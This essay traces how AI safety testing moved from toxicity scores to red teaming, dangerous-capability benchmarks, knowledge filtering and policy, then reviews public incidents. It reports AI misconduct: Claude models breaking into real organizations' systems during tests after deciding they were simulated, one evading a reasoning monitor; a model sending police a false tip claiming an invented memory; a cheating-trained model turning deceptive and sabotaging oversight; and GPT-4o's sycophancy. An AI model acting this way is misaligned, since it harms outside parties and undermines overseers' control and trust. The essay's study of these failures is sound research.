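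The best evidence for the second reading comes from a model that OpenAI trained to cheat on programming tasks. It gave no misaligned answers to the 44 standard prompts, but it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, and its toxic persona feature was more active. So a feature learned largely from abusive characters was a sign of misconduct unrelated to abusive language. But that sign was in the model's activations, and Wang and colleagues graded answers for malice and illegality rather than rudeness, so they did not show that a toxicity score would also have revealed the misconduct.

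Hunter's experiment supports a weaker version of the second reading, in which offensive language can change a model's character but usually changes its manners more. Offensiveness itself may not be the cause. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* describes a similar effect from training on scatological but harmless text, and cites work by Anders Woodruff in which a model became misaligned after training on unusual preferences in art and music, which are not toxic. These results fit OpenAI's finding about the assistant feature, since any training that moves a model far enough from its usual role could weaken that feature and allow other characters to emerge.

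The publication dates are evidence against a strong version of the claim that toxicity distracted researchers from honesty. TruthfulQA appeared a year after RealToxicityPrompts, and Askell and colleagues made honesty one of their three aims a few months later. Honesty research then ran into a problem familiar from toxicity research. Ren and colleagues complain that many developers treated TruthfulQA's convenient score as a measure of honesty when it mostly measured knowledge.

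## Tests and policies for misuse and autonomous action

An answer can be polite, true and honest and still help someone commit a crime. If a user asks a model with internet access to get him a forged passport, the model might send the forger a courteous email, which a toxicity classifier would not flag. To detect the harm, researchers have to consider what the user could do with the model's information, or what the model did for him. Since 2022 they have built tests for both, and companies and governments have changed what they mean by a safe model.

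### Red teaming beyond offensive text

Red teamers began with offensive language and soon found that their methods worked for other harms. Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind automated red teaming in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). One language model wrote questions, a chatbot version of Gopher answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive answers, or 3.7%. The researchers then rewarded the question-writing model whenever it provoked an offensive answer, which raised the rate above 40%. By then 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it often drew offensive answers.

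The researchers found Perspective inaccurate for this purpose because it ignored the earlier turns of a conversation, so they trained their own classifier. But their instructions to the question-writing model still used wording similar to Jigsaw's. They told it to provoke remarks that were "toxic, rude, or disrespectful", and gave threats, insults, identity attacks, profanity and sexually explicit comments as examples. Perspective scored each of those five separately, and the researchers had tested it, so they probably took the list from there.

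Perez and colleagues only had to replace the classifier to look for a different harm. With a rule that flagged any answer sharing 13 consecutive words with the training text, they found 1,709 leaks. In 821 of these, the passage had appeared in the training text just once. When the questions asked for a phone number, 3,206 of 100,000 answers included one. Some were real helplines, such as a suicide hotline, that the chatbot gave out in the wrong context. A toxicity classifier could miss these answers because they could be polite, and Perez and colleagues pointed out that a classifier for hate speech would not detect misinformation either.

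In Anthropic's project that year, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 324 workers made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant "to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The workers chose their own topics and decided what counted as harmful. To sort the results, the researchers wrote 20 topic labels based on earlier lists of language model harms, the industry's content moderation guidelines and the 100 worst conversations. Platform rules thus influenced how these safety researchers classified harm. In a sample of 1,000 attacks, the five most common topics were discrimination, hate speech and offensive language, violence, bullying, and unethical but nonviolent behavior such as lying and cheating.

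The attacks on that last topic succeeded more often than those on the other four. Requests for advice on committing violence also seemed to work better than attempts to draw out offensive language, so the models were apparently better defended against being offensive than against giving harmful help.

Another result casts doubt on toxicity scores as a general measure of safety. The prompt of 14 sample conversations from Anthropic's 2021 work had made the company's models less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, but it gave them almost no protection against human attackers. The researchers suggested that the benchmark's fixed prompts test a model less severely than a person who adapts to its answers.

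The project also missed some dangers. The models had learned from Python code, but no worker asked for a malicious program. The researchers had kept the instructions vague to encourage creativity, and suspected that specialists would have tried such attacks. Some workers did ask how to build a bomb or make methamphetamine, but the researchers doubted that they themselves had the expertise to judge the answers. Telling whether a recipe would work requires a knowledge of chemistry that recognizing an insult does not. The researchers proposed bringing in specialist organizations, and OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 soon relied on outside experts.

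By 2024 the industry's definition of red teaming had also broadened. *STAR* (2024) quotes a definition from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI companies, that covers harmful capabilities and "infrastructural threats" as well as harmful outputs.

### From offensive words to dangerous abilities

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) made the case for the new tests. Its authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. The paper noted that developers already tested models for toxicity, bias and truthfulness, and proposed adding tests for harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It listed nine dangerous capabilities a model might have: cyberattack, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, building AI systems,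 awareness of its own situation, and spreading copies of itself.

Shevlane and colleagues distinguished a model's capability to cause harm from its propensity to do so. A toxicity score measures propensity, because it reflects what the model tends to write. A model that refuses 999 of 1,000 requests for malware has a low propensity to write it, but may still be highly capable of doing so, and someone who gets past its refusals can use that capability. They therefore recommended treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued harmful goals of its own. Worrying test results could justify delaying or stopping its training.

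The paper left out harms from models that do important jobs badly, and harms that depend mainly on how a model interacts with society and the economy. Its reasons were that ordinary accuracy tests suit the first kind and that testing a model reveals little about the second. The bad advice about warfarin and ibuprofen would have fallen outside its scope, as would many of the 21 risks DeepMind had listed in 2021.

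*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public test of knowledge, one component of dangerous capability. Academics and consultants wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, at a cost of more than $200,000. Publishing the dangerous facts would have been unsafe, so the questions cover related knowledge that someone would probably need to develop a dangerous capability. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question.

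Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing will get about 25% right by guessing. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is:

score = k + (1 − k) / 4

A score of 50% thus corresponds to knowing roughly a third of the answers. A low score is easier to interpret than a high one, because a model that does badly probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, while one that does well may still be unable to combine facts into a workable plan.

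*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests models' actions rather than their knowledge. It contains 110 malicious tasks, expanded to 440 by varying their wording and level of detail. The tasks fall into 11 categories: fraud, cybercrime, self-harm, harassment, sexual content, copyright, drugs, disinformation, hate, violence and terrorism. Most of these categories are familiar from social media moderation, but here each task requires a model to act, using between two and eight harmless imitations of tools such as a search engine or an email program.

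One of the tasks is to find a passport forger on the dark web and order a passport. The scoring program checks whether the model being tested used the search, web page and email tools, used them in the right order, and wrote to the right address. Another language model judges only whether the email orders the passport. The model being tested can earn partial credit. Each task also has a harmless counterpart, such as reporting a lost passport to a consulate, to show whether a model that fails is refusing or is unable to do the task.

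Andriushchenko and colleagues found that many leading models of 2024 carried out openly malicious tasks without being tricked into it. A standard prompt for getting past a chatbot's refusals also worked on agents with small changes, and the models remained competent afterward. This suggests that safety training for conversation did not fully carry over to tool use. The tasks were fairly easy and the requests explicit, so the test shows less about users who hide a bad purpose or models that cause harm without being asked.

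Like Perspective, these tests were quick and cheap to use. A program can grade a multiple-choice exam, and a full run of AgentHarm on GPT-4o took about ten minutes and cost a few dollars.

### Cyber evaluations in 2026

By 2026 government evaluators were measuring how far a model could get through an entire attack. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. NIST reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The American models that were best at hacking at the time averaged 28.5.

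The evaluators also tested whether models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, scored 24%. The hardest goal was to use flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages, to run any code the attacker wanted. Kimi K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models averaged 20.

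These figures compare the models' abilities and are a misleading guide to which model would be more useful to a criminal. A weaker model that cooperates may be more useful than a stronger one that refuses. The evaluators had switched off the American models' outer layer of safeguards, which is active in the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests.

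The gap between open and closed models was also narrowing. The British institute put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A company can withdraw a closed model, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The institute therefore warned that open models' growing capabilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

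### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Developers still remove text before training, as they did with Shutterstock's word list and toxicity classifiers, but some now remove information they consider dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied how well this protects open-weight models, whose users can undo most safety training with a little fine-tuning. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the British institute and Oxford, reasoned that a model would be harder to misuse if it had never learned the dangerous material.

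They used a language model to list technical terms from about 24,000 biology documents and flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. This caught 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining, about the same share as Shutterstock's list had removed from C4.

Because this list also caught harmless documents, O'Brien's team trained a classifier to recheck the flagged documents. In the final stage of training, the list flagged 9.4% of the documents, and the classifier cleared nearly half of them, leaving 5% to remove. For some versions of the model, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the list flagged.

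The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. The filtered models did much worse on WMDP's biology questions but no worse on tests of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biology text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by other methods. That is still a modest amount of computing, but an attacker would also need suitable text, and the WMDP material had been expensive to produce.

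A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone put in its prompt or that it found through a search tool, so filtering is a weaker safeguard for agents with internet access. None of the defenses the researchers tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. They also tried teaching the models false biology, which did not help. All the results come from multiple-choice questions and fairly small models that had no training as assistants.

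*Deep Ignorance* seems to contradict the experiment by Li, Chen and colleagues in which a model trained partly on 4chan text became easier to detoxify. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering out toxic text has a different effect from filtering out technical knowledge. Toxicity is a propensity that a model can display without precise knowledge, and a model may need some exposure to abuse to learn to avoid it. Technical knowledge comes from a small number of documents, and a model that was not trained on them cannot easily infer their contents. This is a hypothesis, but it would explain why filtering did badly against offensive language and might do well against dangerous facts.

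Moonshot applied the idea to a commercial model in October 2026, amid growing fears that autonomous AI would make hacking easier (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). The company removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training because it planned to release the model's parameters. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) gives results from Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. A version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

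The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3:

(90.5 − 81) / (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 0.17

One likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to increase. On a test of coding agents, the released model scored within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A filter can remove descriptions of attacks, but a model that understands how software works can work out many of those attacks without them. If so, biology was an easier case for O'Brien's team because its dangerous facts are harder to deduce.

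Moonshot said it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models could do. By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash had already scored 85.7% on the same test. The cuts left Kimi K3.1 Pro slightly behind V4.1-Flash, which it would otherwise have beaten.

### Company rules and release decisions

OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a related change in how companies train models. Earlier training had taught models to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either answer fully or refuse. This worked badly for questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework may be planning a display or a bomb, and the wording seldom shows which.

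Under the new method, OpenAI grades the answer instead of the request. It gives each answer one score for helpfulness and another for safety, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them to get the reward. To take invented numbers, detailed instructions for an explosive might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1, while general advice on handling fireworks might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. OpenAI reported that models trained this way were more helpful and that their remaining mistakes were less severe. The company was again judging the model's text, as toxicity researchers had, but now by what the text would enable a reader to do.

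In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to what people intend, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also dropped much of its detailed advice on style. The models may not behave as the document describes, but inoffensive language is clearly a small part of OpenAI's stated aim.

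Release decisions are stronger evidence of changed priorities. Companies publish safety test results in system cards, or model cards, and O'Brien and colleagues quote three from 2025. Google warned that an update to Gemini 2.5 Pro might soon be able to give beginners harmful help. Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT Agent. In the last two cases, concern about a dangerous capability changed how the company released its product.

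These documents still included tests for offensive text alongside the newer tests. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, for example, reported how well the model followed rules on hate and sexual content, as well as results on deception, sycophancy and biological risk.

### Government priorities

The British government broke more sharply with the toxicity framing on February 14, 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

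*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) cites a distinction between security, which is protection from deliberate threats such as an attacker, and safety, which also covers situations that are likely to hurt people without anyone intending it. This distinction helps explain what the new name left out. A chatbot that helps a criminal write malware is a problem for both security and safety, while one that serves speakers of African American English badly is a problem only for safety.

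In June 2025 the United States also dropped "Safety" from the name of its institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The following month President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that required federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order cited models that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures as a problem, and described diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology. It did not forbid companies to sell other models elsewhere.

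American policy therefore still covered the content of model output, under a different standard. NIST published an evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that listed results on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics, and also gave each model a "CCP alignment score", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. Like a toxicity score, it rates the content of a text, but the government chose a different kind of objectionable content to measure.

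### Why priorities changed

Stronger models are the best-supported explanation for these tests and policies. Even Kimi K3, which trailed the best American models, could get through half of a long network attack, which was far beyond GPT-2. Shevlane's team justified their proposal by what future models might be able to do, and mentioned toxicity only as one of the things developers already measured. But some of the concern preceded these abilities. In a 2022 survey they cite, 36% of AI researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as a nuclear war.

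Criticism of toxicity research probably had a smaller effect. By 2021, researchers had documented Perspective's bias and the harm that filters did to minority dialects. *Deep Ignorance* cites several of those studies, but as warnings about how to build a filter. None of the main papers on dangerous capabilities bases its argument on Perspective's faults. The criticism may have discouraged people from relying on toxicity scores but not determined what they studied next.

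Commercial interest affected both the old and new priorities. A company selling a chatbot wants to avoid embarrassing text, but its customers also dislike needless refusals, which gives it a reason to adopt something like safe completions. A company selling agents has to worry about what those agents do in customers' accounts. Companies also have to consider legal liability. According to Forum AI, a federal judge in a lawsuit against Character.AI did not accept the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's answers. The parties settled in early 2026, so higher courts have not decided the question.

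Politics came too late to have started the change. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, *The WMDP Benchmark* and *AgentHarm* all appeared between May 2023 and October 2024, before Britain renamed its institute and before the American order. Concern about weapons also survived a change of president. The abstract of *The WMDP Benchmark* originally cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and a revised version cites the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for the same dangers. Politics does explain why government bodies stopped working on bias, since stronger models did not make that work less useful.

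### The dispute over the word "safety"

By 2022 some people who worried that AI threatened human survival were complaining that companies were calling censorship "safety". When an image generator refused a harmless request and cited safety, users laughed at the whole subject. The critics also objected that a filter hides a model's bad output without changing the model, so it can make a system look safer than it is. They advised companies to say openly when a restriction existed to avoid lawsuits, and to use separate terms for reducing bias and preventing catastrophe. Some compared the filters to the showy cleaning of surfaces during the Covid pandemic.

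Others in the same circles disagreed, pointing out that users had manipulated a GPT-3 bot into making violent threats, which was a good reason for some filtering. They also doubted that many people felt safer because a program had declined to draw something. Researchers concerned with catastrophe had been quarrelling with those concerned with present harms long before these filters existed, and better wording would not have settled the dispute.

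Free-speech critics objected instead that a few companies were deciding what everyone could say or read. Many of these critics were conservatives who thought the companies favored the left, but people on the left also objected to the suppression of sex education and gay and transgender subjects. The filtering of C4 shows that the second group had a point. According to the Forum AI essay, years of arguing over whether posts should stay up had divided people into opposing camps, one concerned with "censorship" and the other with "safety". The essay warns that blocking users' questions to a chatbot revives this argument. The American order does not resolve it, because officials still have to decide which answers are neutral.

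Ethics scholars object that the turn toward catastrophe has narrowed the field again. In De and colleagues' summary of this argument, some writers say that talk of extinction distracts from misinformation, inequality and environmental damage, which are already happening. Others say that the funding, prizes and student groups around AI safety encourage everyone to study the same problems in the same way. De and colleagues also examined 75 public safety documents from three AI companies. They found that the companies described risks as vast and urgent, and divided responsibility among themselves, users and governments without making clear who would be accountable when something went wrong. They argue that researchers who adopt the companies' definition of safety also adopt their priorities.

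A study of public documents can show how companies describe safety, but not how much research that description prevented. Silva's counts of conference papers only partly support the scholars, since hardly any of the safety papers were about catastrophic capabilities either. AgentHarm still includes hate and harassment among the things a model should refuse. The British institute's decision not to focus on bias is the clearest example of a narrower field.

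## Incidents in public use

Another way to judge the toxicity framing is to ask whether scoring a system's text for toxicity would have revealed known failures that harmed or alarmed people outside the company that made it. A developer can score a system's answers to test prompts before release, or score every message as the system writes it, and the second check would catch some failures that the first would miss. The answers for the following cases are estimates based on how Perspective behaved in audits, not on scores of the original text.

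### Tay and Grok

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot aimed at people aged 18 to 24, on Twitter in March 2016. Within 24 hours, users had baited it into racist and antisemitic posts, including praise of Hitler, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Microsoft took Tay offline and apologized in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). BBC's *Tay* reports that the company blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people".

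Perspective was still 11 months from launch. A classifier like it would probably have flagged most of the tweets as Tay wrote them, though perhaps not all, since Tay also denied the Holocaust, which can be done without offensive language. Scoring Tay's answers before launch would have been less useful, because the worst ones depended on what hostile users typed. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. Red-teamers as determined as those users might have found it. Microsoft seems to have overcorrected with its next chatbot, Zo, which avoided the subject of Islam.

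Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on X (formerly Twitter). In July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced the posts to a July 7 update that had accidentally restored old instructions for interpreting users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

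Automatic scoring would have revealed this problem almost at once, though a few posts that made insinuations about Jewish surnames without using slurs might have scored lower. xAI's remedy was similar to a toxicity filter. The company said it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". The computer scientist Talia Ringer called such filters "Band-Aids" and thought a real fix would probably require retraining, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. A filter would have kept the posts from readers while xAI worked on the cause, although it leaves the model unchanged. Running a fixed set of test questions after every change to Grok's instructions might have caught the fault before anyone saw it.

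In May 2025, Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a chatbot before each conversation. A toxicity score would have been of limited use here, because a calmly worded paragraph may score low even if it is false. Checking whether answers addressed the question could have found the problem, since many of the users had asked about something else.

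### Bing's chatbot

In February 2023 Microsoft let a group of testers try a chatbot built into its search engine, Bing. The chatbot told the Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien that he was ugly, short and overweight, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023). In a conversation with Kevin Roose of The New York Times, it called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and insisted that he did not really love his spouse. When Roose tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake, the chatbot gave him detailed advice and then went back to declaring its love.

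A toxicity score would have flagged the insults to O'Brien, but probably not most of the conversation with Roose, who said it disturbed him so much that he couldn't sleep. "I just want to love you" has little in common with the comments that Jigsaw's raters called toxic.

Microsoft attributed the trouble to the length of conversations. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of testing, it wrote that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. In a second post under the same title, it limited users to 5 exchanges per conversation and 50 per day. RealToxicityPrompts could not have exposed this kind of fault because its continuations were short. Long conversations with people who argued, flirted or complained would have been a better test.

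Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, said the bad conversations were "literally a handful" among as many as a million tester previews. If failures are that rare, a test based on ordinary conversations has to be enormous. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 goes badly wrong. The number of conversations, n, that gives a 95% chance of finding at least one failure comes from:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^n = 0.95

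n ≈ 300,000

But several reporters had strange conversations within days, which suggests that the risk was much higher for people who talked to the chatbot at length about itself or about feelings. An average of toxicity scores or complaints over all testers does not show that difference. Mehdi said Microsoft had not expected anyone to spend hours on personal subjects.

### The GPT-4o update

By April 25, 2025, OpenAI had finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT wrote them in uplifting language, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*,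 which credits Bloomberg. A toxicity classifier would probably have given the reply a low score, even though the reply could have harmed someone who really had an eating disorder.

OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, and OpenAI believed that this reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

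The update had passed OpenAI's automatic tests. Users in a small trial seemed to like it, just as participants in the later experiments seemed to like sycophantic chatbots. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-launch tests didn't include one for sycophancy, and it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision, added a sycophancy test and promised that problems with a model's personality could stop a release.

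The newer safety priorities did not prevent this failure. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users, and OpenAI also checked its most advanced models for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work did not affect release decisions. OpenAI therefore knew of the danger but tested for misuse instead, much as earlier developers had known about risks involving fraud and private data but tested for toxicity.

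### Lawsuits over suicides

Several families have sued chatbot companies after a relative's suicide. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship and failed to respond properly when he spoke of suicide. The parties settled in early 2026, so no trial tested her claims.

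In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI. They allege that over several months ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information that helped him end his life. OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had violated the company's terms of use by bypassing ChatGPT's safeguards.

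If the allegations are accurate, a toxicity score would have detected little of the harm. Perspective's separate score for sexually explicit language might have flagged some of the Character.AI messages. But the harm the families describe came mostly from warmth, agreement and information, none of which makes a reader leave a conversation. The Raine complaint describes a user who kept returning for months.

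The parents' complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation system, another kind of classifier, flagged 377 messages in Raine's chats for self-harm, but that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. If this is true, the classifier worked but OpenAI had no adequate plan for acting on its warnings, and a better score would not have solved that problem.

OpenAI was already testing how its models answered questions about suicide, but long conversations were again a problem. In August 2025 the company acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation grew. A more realistic test would simulate a person whose distress builds over weeks and have clinicians judge the replies.

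Lawsuits cannot show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them may have found help through a chatbot, and they would have had no reason to sue.

### Break-ins during tests

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models, during tests, broke into the computer systems of real organizations that had nothing to do with the tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), each model had to find information hidden on another computer in a fictional scenario. Each model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it online.

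One model took login details from a real company and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. The model had initially reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then convinced itself that its environment was simulated. The first two organizations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

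A toxicity score would not have detected the attack, since the models were writing commands and technical reasoning. Tests like AgentHarm would probably not have helped much either, because they measure whether a model obeys a malicious request, and nobody had asked these models to attack a real company.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic (2026) concluded instead that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It found no sign that they had goals of their own or had tried to hide what they did. Anthropic still believed that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents, but isolation is not always possible. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026)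 reports that in a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misbehavior this serious. The company had never run a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and could not be solved within the permitted area. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

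The company also checked whether its monitoring software would have caught the three incidents it had studied closely. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught this behavior reliably. Another set of monitors checks a model's written reasoning afterward for sabotage or recklessness. These caught two of the incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, classifying its actions as harmless because of its repeated claims to be in a simulation. Like a toxicity classifier, these monitors relied on the model's own words, although they checked for something far more relevant than rudeness.

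### A false murder tip

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages for Anthropic. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description of a suspect. It ended by politely asking the police to get in touch if the information was relevant.

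Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. Anthropic told them about it on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

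The tip would almost certainly have had a low toxicity score. An honesty test would come closer to identifying the problem, since the model claimed a memory it could not have had. But the same sentences would have been harmless in a short story, and they were dangerous here because the model sent them to the police. Anthropic's instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. A rule requiring a person's approval before any submission would have stopped the tip without anyone having to judge its wording.

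Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) grouped the tip with other unintended actions on real websites and said the cases the company had found had "minimal real-world impact". The company still turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior.

### Sexualized images made without consent

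Some content that people once classed as indecent still harms people. From late December 2025, users on X asked Grok to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or see-through clothing. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. In January 2026, X first limited the feature to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people in this way.

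A toxicity score would also have been little use here, because it measures text, and a request to put someone in a bikini can be short and polite. An image classifier trained to find nudity would have caught some of the pictures but missed those showing swimwear. No classifier can determine from a picture whether the person in it agreed. Testers could have found the problem before release by uploading photographs of volunteers and asking Grok to undress them.

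Older decency standards are a poor guide to this harm because they are based on whether a picture offends the people who see it. Tumblr's 2018 ban on adult content covered nude photographs people posted of themselves, but would have allowed a faked picture of a stranger in a bikini. The Take It Down Act, a US law enacted in May 2025, instead makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI, though its definition of intimate may not cover swimwear. A company that dismissed all rules about sexual content as prudishness would overlook serious harm to the people shown.

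### What notorious cases leave out

These cases are a poor guide to how often each kind of failure happens. Anyone can see what is wrong with a chatbot that praises Hitler, and a screenshot is enough for a news story. A polite but wrong answer about taking two medicines together may go unreported because it harms one person, who never learns the cause.

Counts of public incidents leave out the answers that a filter blocked. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 abusive answers and 20 polite but dangerous ones, and a toxicity filter blocks 990 of the abusive answers and none of the dangerous ones. The public then sees 10 abusive answers and 20 dangerous ones. Someone counting incidents would wrongly conclude that abuse was the smaller problem and that the filter hardly mattered.

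The number of known incidents also depends on how hard companies look. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests and missed one of the four break-ins. Its second covered roughly 481 million. Software picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the search found no other case as serious. A company that never searched would have had nothing to disclose and might have looked safer. Most explanations of the incidents come from the operators, who have reputations and lawsuits to consider.

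No single test is meant to catch everything, so a failure that a toxicity score would have missed counts against the toxicity framing only if the operator relied on that score instead of running a more suitable test. OpenAI blamed the lack of a test for sycophancy, and Anthropic blamed the lack of a particular kind of hacking exercise. Neither company said that low toxicity scores had reassured it.
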